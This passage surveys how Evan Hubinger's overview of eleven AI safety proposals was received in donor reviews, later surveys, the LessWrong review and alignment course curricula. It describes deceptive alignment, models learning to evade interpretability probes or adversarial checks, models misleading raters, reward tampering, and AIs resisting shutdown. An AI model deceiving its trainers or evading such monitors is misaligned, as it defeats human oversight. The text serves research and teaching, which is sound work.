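Larks compared the reviews to the work of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to that of a securities analyst. In each review, Larks summarises what the organisations published during the year, compares it with their spending, and estimates how long their money will last. At the end of 2020, for instance, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had about $13.4 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend $6.5 million in the next year, so its money would last roughly 2.1 years.

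The 2020 review lists Hubinger's overview in the institute's entry as one of three forum posts by its staff that Larks found insightful. Larks had not seen a post of this type before and thought it did "a great job". Larks also argues for judging competitiveness because a perfectly safe system is no good if somebody else outcompetes it with a riskier one. The institute kept most of its research private, so posts like this were among the few things a donor could judge it by. Larks used the overview as evidence about Hubinger's employer, so it hardly mattered which of the eleven proposals was best.

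Shah recommended the 2020 review to anyone who wanted to donate to work on alignment or on risks to humanity's survival, and called it "a stark demonstration" of how much research his own newsletter missed. One donor reported using it to evaluate organisations quickly when a donation-matching campaign began. But such reviews are less reliable for large academic groups, which publish far more than one reviewer can read. Larks covered only a sample of the work from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and warned that this understated its output. In 2021 Larks also told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation reviewed, because some conflicts had to stay private.

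Nanda had spent a year trying to get into alignment research and had found the field confusing. He sorted the work into five kinds by the reasons behind it:

- work that addresses a particular story of how AI could cause a catastrophe;
- plans for building safe AI;
- work that should help in many different scenarios;
- attempts to clear up confused concepts;
- efforts to bring more people into the field.

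Only the second kind corresponds to Hubinger's list. In that category, Nanda describes three plans and refers readers to the overview for more. He later explained that he knew the most about these three, had seen the most work on them and thought them the most useful to newcomers. The overview includes two of them, amplification and debate, but omits assistance games, which is a real gap. In this approach, which comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI starts out uncertain about what people want and infers it from their behaviour.

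Nanda counts interpretability among the work that should help in many scenarios, so a researcher can pursue it without believing in any particular plan. Hubinger instead treats it as part of each proposal, which shows what the tools would have to do. Nanda also describes a catastrophe in which many people have powerful AIs and fail to coordinate. Hubinger's four criteria don't cover this, so a proposal could satisfy all of them and do nothing to prevent it.

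Larsen and Lifland cover 24 organisations, academic labs and projects, from DeepMind to one person's summer project, and give each one's main problem, approach and size. One entry, with about four researchers, covers work on using the human brain as a model for advanced AI, which is close to what the reader worried about recursive supervision had asked for. Larsen and Lifland list the overview among earlier surveys and also cite its eleven proposals as examples of how preventing deception and inner alignment failure depends on interpretability. They knew of no way to do it without interpretability, and thought this helped explain why Christiano's Alignment Research Center was trying to build a "reporter", a second model that would output the first model's beliefs about the world.

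Larsen and Lifland's verdicts are personal and often depend on forecasts. Lifland was very excited about a project to test whether language models were capable of seeking power, mainly because it could show how well the models understood their own situation. Larsen thought there was about a 70% chance that AI capabilities would jump too fast for such tests to help. Because this forecast is stated, readers who expect slower progress can discount Larsen's doubts. The verdicts on different groups are still not comparable, because each depends on different considerations.

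Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) covers many more topics in less depth. It organises about 800 links, and its writers, who were not specialists in most of the topics, spent only about two hours on each entry. The entries follow a template. On the website version, the entry on weak-to-strong generalization explains the idea of using weaker models to supervise stronger ones and how this is supposed to make AI safer. It also classes the work as engineering aimed at the average case, gives an estimate of 2 to 20 full-time equivalent workers, and lists researchers and papers.

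Debate shows how Arb Research's shallow review differs from Hubinger's overview. The review takes one sentence to state the hope behind debate, which is that in the limit true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. Hubinger examined that hope, and the practical obstacles to it, at length. His overview would be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on debate, though the shallow review would be better for finding recent papers.

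### Whether anyone else used common criteria

None of these later surveys judges every proposal by the same criteria. The 2025 shallow review comes closest, because it tags agendas with problems from a list that the researcher David Dalrymple published in 2023. On the review's website, 24 agendas have the tag for the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six have the tag for corrigibility, the problem that an AI pursuing a goal has reasons to resist being shut down or modified. Another tag, for the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first, is close to Hubinger's concern with competitiveness.

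A tag shows which problem an agenda could help with but not whether the agenda is likely to succeed, so two agendas with the same tags might have very different prospects. Hubinger answered the same four questions about each of the eleven proposals, which gives readers 44 assessments to compare and dispute.

Others did not do the same partly because much alignment research isn't meant to be a complete plan. It makes little sense to ask whether a deception detector is outer aligned, because it is a check on some other model and not a way of training one to do useful work. A survey of all alignment research would have to leave many cells blank. Hubinger avoided this by building complete proposals himself. The narrow selection that Ngo and others questioned allowed him to apply the same criteria to every proposal.

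### How the list has aged

Researchers are still working on debate, which has its own entry in Arb Research's 2025 review. The review also covers reward learning and other ways for AIs to supervise stronger AIs, but microscope AI appears only as a cross-reference. Hubinger's eleven proposals omit several approaches that are now prominent, including written constitutions for models, monitoring of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, removal of dangerous material from training data, and "control", which tries to get useful work safely from a model that may be working against its developers. Interpretability remains central, but *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a July 2026 meeting, describes probes of a model's internals that the model learns to evade. Hubinger had feared that a model might similarly learn to pass the check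 in relaxed adversarial training.

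## Use in courses and later research

### Early readers

A moderator of LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many posts with the Alignment Forum, soon promoted the overview to the site's readers. The moderator had found very little writing of this kind and liked seeing the proposals analysed on the same four dimensions. But the moderator also found the post "a bit intimidating and dense", expected many others to feel the same, and suggested only that more paragraph breaks might help. Another reader, who had been about to organise a discussion of current safety proposals for 7 June, decided to make the overview its subject.

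In July 2020 Hubinger explained the criteria to a wider audience in *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He and the host, Lucas Perry, who has no background in computer science, spent about 26 minutes on how inner alignment fails and about five in total on the two kinds of competitiveness. They then spent about 14 minutes assessing three proposals: imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training, debate, and microscope AI.

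The overview does not rank its proposals, but Hubinger said on the podcast that imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training was the one he worked on most and was probably most optimistic about. He also explained more clearly how checking for a simpler property such as myopia could rule out deception. Developers need an easily recognised set of models that includes all the deceptive ones, and they train their model to stay out of that set. In the same way, if every poisonous mushroom in a wood had white gills, a forager could stay safe by avoiding all white-gilled mushrooms, as long as there were enough others to eat.

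Hubinger preferred to rule out models that care about reward beyond the current training episode, leaving only myopic ones. This works only if an overseer can recognise the non-myopic models and the myopic ones are still good enough to compete. Both conditions were doubtful, because there was no test for myopia and Ngo had argued against myopic training.

On the podcast Hubinger also argued that training might produce deception more easily than sincere obedience. An obedient model needs something like a pointer to the part of its knowledge that represents what its trainers want. If the pointer is slightly wrong, the model pursues the wrong thing, much as a young animal may imprint on a human caretaker instead of its mother. A deceptive model avoids this problem because it tries to do well in training for its own reasons, so it corrects any misunderstanding of the training objective that it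 discovers. Experiments would have to check the argument's assumptions about which changes are easier for training to make.

Perry suggested that AI companies could measure competitiveness and pass the results to powerful decision makers, who would then choose a strategy for all the companies. Hubinger agreed, but when a reader later asked about this, he said he had misheard the question and thought Perry was asking whether governance researchers should think about competitiveness at all.

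### The 2020 Review

In LessWrong's annual review, users vote on which older posts made a significant intellectual contribution. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, users nominated 400 posts from 2020. Of these, 121 received at least one written review and went to a final vote, in which 211 people cast 2,877 votes.

One reviewer called the overview the best summary of the field they knew of. They praised its use of both alignment and competitiveness, and had been referring people to it for current alignment strategies. Another reviewer thought it might be "one of the most important texts of the last decade". The review's organiser gave the first reviewer a $100 prize and expected that their comments had helped the overview rank highly. LessWrong later included the overview in its collection of winning posts, along with the introduction to the 2019 paper on inner alignment and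 Turner's essay against the inner/outer split.

The voters were users of the site where many of them had first read the post. Their votes are good evidence that people already interested in alignment found it useful, but little evidence of its reputation among other machine learning researchers.

### AGI Safety Fundamentals

Effective Altruism Cambridge, a community group, started the reading course AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2021, with a curriculum by Ngo. Participants meet each week in groups of four to six to discuss the readings with a facilitator. As of November 2021, the most recent round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

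The best evidence that the first version of the course used the overview is the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which its compilers adapted from the course. The list requires the overview's introduction and its third, eighth and ninth proposals, and suggests the second and seventh as background. The compilers did not copy the course exactly. They probably split one week in two, because the list has two weeks on how AI might cause a catastrophe, with the same exercises in both. But the list also requires a post on whether people will build AI with goals, which a participant in the first round remembered as required reading and which the revised course made optional. The list therefore seems to follow the first version, which probably required the overview too.

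The selection suits the week's topic, "Decomposing tasks for outer alignment". The three required proposals cover amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate, which all help people supervise work they cannot judge unaided. The second proposal introduces imitative amplification and the third changes the safeguard, while the seventh introduces reward modelling and the eighth makes it recursive. The list omits microscope AI, STEM AI and the two proposals that add reinforcement learning to amplification. The course uses the overview to teach a few techniques and leaves out much of the comparison between all eleven proposals.

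Even this selection lets students compare proposals. A reader asked Hubinger whether the third and eighth would ever behave differently, since copying a person and maximising what the person values might produce the same behaviour. Hubinger replied that imitation copies both a person's values and how the person pursues them. Reward learning copies only the values, so the model might pursue them in ways the person would never have thought of. For example, if a hospital manager wants shorter waiting times, a model that imitates the manager might suggest hiring more nurses, while one that maximises a reward learned from the manager might shorten the queue by frightening patients away.

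Students learned about inner alignment mainly from other readings. The required readings include the introduction to the 2019 paper in the second week and its discussion of deceptive alignment in the third, but the overview only in the sixth. In one exercise, students decide whether well-known examples of AI systems exploiting badly written objectives are failures of outer alignment, inner alignment or both. For these students, the overview's introduction mainly added the two kinds of competitiveness.

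### Later versions of the course

In November 2021 Ngo published a revised curriculum with the overview missing from its core readings. The week on decomposing tasks instead had about two hours of reading on individual techniques:

- a paper on summarising whole books by first summarising their parts;
- an explanation of how to divide up a thinking task among many helpers;
- a blog post on debate;
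- a paper on amplification with some small experiments.

A likely reason for the change is that the book-summarising paper had come out that year, so students could now read about a language model that used one of these ideas on a realistic task. The overview's density may have been another, since the course was also meant for people without a machine learning background.

Ngo's 2022 curriculum does not list the overview among the core or further readings for any week. It now mainly calls outer alignment "reward misspecification" and inner alignment "goal misgeneralization", and gives the older terms in brackets. The main reading on goal misgeneralization is an experimental paper on agents that learn the wrong goal, and the 2019 paper has moved to the further readings.

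| Version | Title of the week on decomposing tasks | Place of the overview | Main reading on inner alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| List adapted from the early course | Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Introduction and three proposals required, two as background | The 2019 paper |
| November 2021 | Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Not a core reading | The 2019 paper |
| 2022 | Decomposing tasks for better supervision | Not a core or further reading | Experiments on goal misgeneralization |

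Some of the overview's questions remain in the 2022 course as exercises and discussion prompts. In one prompt, students consider how much it matters for "training economically competitive agents" that debate only trains models to answer questions. This is close to asking whether debate is performance competitive. In another, they consider how amplification by imitation would differ from amplification by reinforcement learning.

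An exercise on interpretability resembles Hubinger's worry about relaxed adversarial training. If developers train a network to avoid some kind of thinking, the network might continue it in a form they can't detect. Students choose a trait that current tools can detect, then design an experiment to test whether training removes the trait or hides it.

Ngo also describes a trade-off between power and alignment. Copying human behaviour gives a model the fewest reasons to misbehave, but makes it hard to exceed human ability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward surprising solutions that work, but also manipulation. Hubinger makes similar comparisons throughout the overview, but other alignment researchers were asking the same questions, so the resemblance does not show that Ngo took them from him.

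A follow-up course, Alignment 201, is for people who have finished the first course and studied deep learning and reinforcement learning. Ngo organised its weeks around research problems such as preventing misgeneralization and interpreting networks. Judging by their titles, none of the weeks appears to compare complete plans for building safe AI.

### Outer and inner alignment at MIT

The older terms have lasted better elsewhere. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week introductory reading group, has a week each on outer and inner alignment but none on competitiveness. It covers debate under "Control & Scalable Oversight", alongside monitoring and using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

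MIT's outline for *Week 2*, the outer alignment week, does not include the overview among its core or recommended readings. The core readings are mostly about observed behaviour, such as models learning to mislead the people who rate their answers. In 2020 Hubinger had to reason about most such failures in theory, so a course that can now teach from examples needs his analysis less.

The reading group also draws the line between inner and outer alignment differently, placing reward tampering under inner alignment. By Hubinger's definition, tampering could be an outer alignment problem, which is why Shah objected to judging objectives by their optimum. The MIT course avoids this difficulty by treating outer alignment as the gap between what people want and the imperfect proxy they train on, without asking what a perfect optimiser would do. This approach is easier to teach and test, but it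 doesn't settle whether an objective would remain safe for a much more capable model.

### Links from later posts

At least 74 posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum link to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, counting cross-posts once. Nineteen are from the last seven months of 2020, 20 from 2021, 25 from 2022 and nine from 2023. Interest therefore outlasted the overview's place in the course, but fell sharply after 2022.

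Many of the links to the overview are incidental. Six are in issues of the Alignment Newsletter, and four are in posts about the LessWrong review or the book that came out of it. Others are in advice for newcomers, including a list of next steps for people who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals at the University of Michigan, so some students may still have found the overview after the course stopped assigning it.

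The titles of posts that link to the overview give a rough idea of which parts interested people. Nine mention interpretability or transparency, four mention inner or outer alignment, and none mentions competitiveness. This fits Hubinger's view that all eleven proposals need some way to interpret a model. An interpretability researcher could cite the overview to explain what interpretability tools were for without favouring any one proposal.

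In *Interpretability's Alignment-Solving Potential* (2022), Evan R. Murphy imagined seven ways in which interpretability research might succeed, and considered how each would affect the four criteria and particular proposals from Hubinger's list. Murphy started with a tool and asked which proposals it would help, reversing Hubinger's method of asking what tools each proposal needed. Murphy's approach is more useful to someone deciding what to work on, because one tool could help several proposals.

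### Hubinger's replacement for the criteria

Hubinger revised the criteria in *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021). He proposed that developers write a "training story" with two parts. The training goal describes what kind of algorithm they want the model to learn and why that would be good. The training rationale explains why they expect training to produce that algorithm. Each part has to pass tests of alignment and competitiveness.

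| Criterion in the overview | Closest test of a training story | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Training goal alignment | Would the intended model be safe? |
| Inner alignment | Training rationale alignment | Will training produce the intended model? |
| Training competitiveness | Training rationale competitiveness | Can a team afford to train it this way? |
| Performance competitiveness | Training goal competitiveness | Would the intended model be capable enough? |

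The competitiveness tests are much the same as before. The alignment tests change more, because the intended model no longer has to pursue the training objective.

Hubinger said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that microscope AI was in some sense not outer aligned, since a model that really tried to predict as well as possible would not be doing good things for the world. He also said that the developers want a model that has learned useful facts, without trying to achieve anything or searching for ways to reach a goal. Applying the outer alignment criterion to microscope AI therefore means assessing a model that its developers don't intend to build.

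With a training story, the developers would give that passive predictor as their training goal, and critics could ask whether it would be safe and useful. The rationale would be that a simple prediction objective is unlikely to produce a model with goals, and that transparency tools could detect one if it did. Critics could challenge that rationale separately. It is still as hard to determine whether training produces a passive predictor, but the proposal no longer fails a test that has little to do with its plan.

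The change also addresses part of an objection Turner published a year later, that a training objective need not resemble the goal developers want a model to learn. Under the new tests, rewarding a dog for lifting its front paws is acceptable if there is good reason to think this will teach it to stand.

Hubinger and several colleagues used the newer tests in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on how to get useful work safely from models that predict text. They discuss outer alignment, inner alignment and competitiveness separately, and assess competitiveness for both the training rationale and the training goal. Hubinger's own research therefore kept the overview's distinction between the cost of training and the usefulness of the result, under different names, after the course had dropped the overview.
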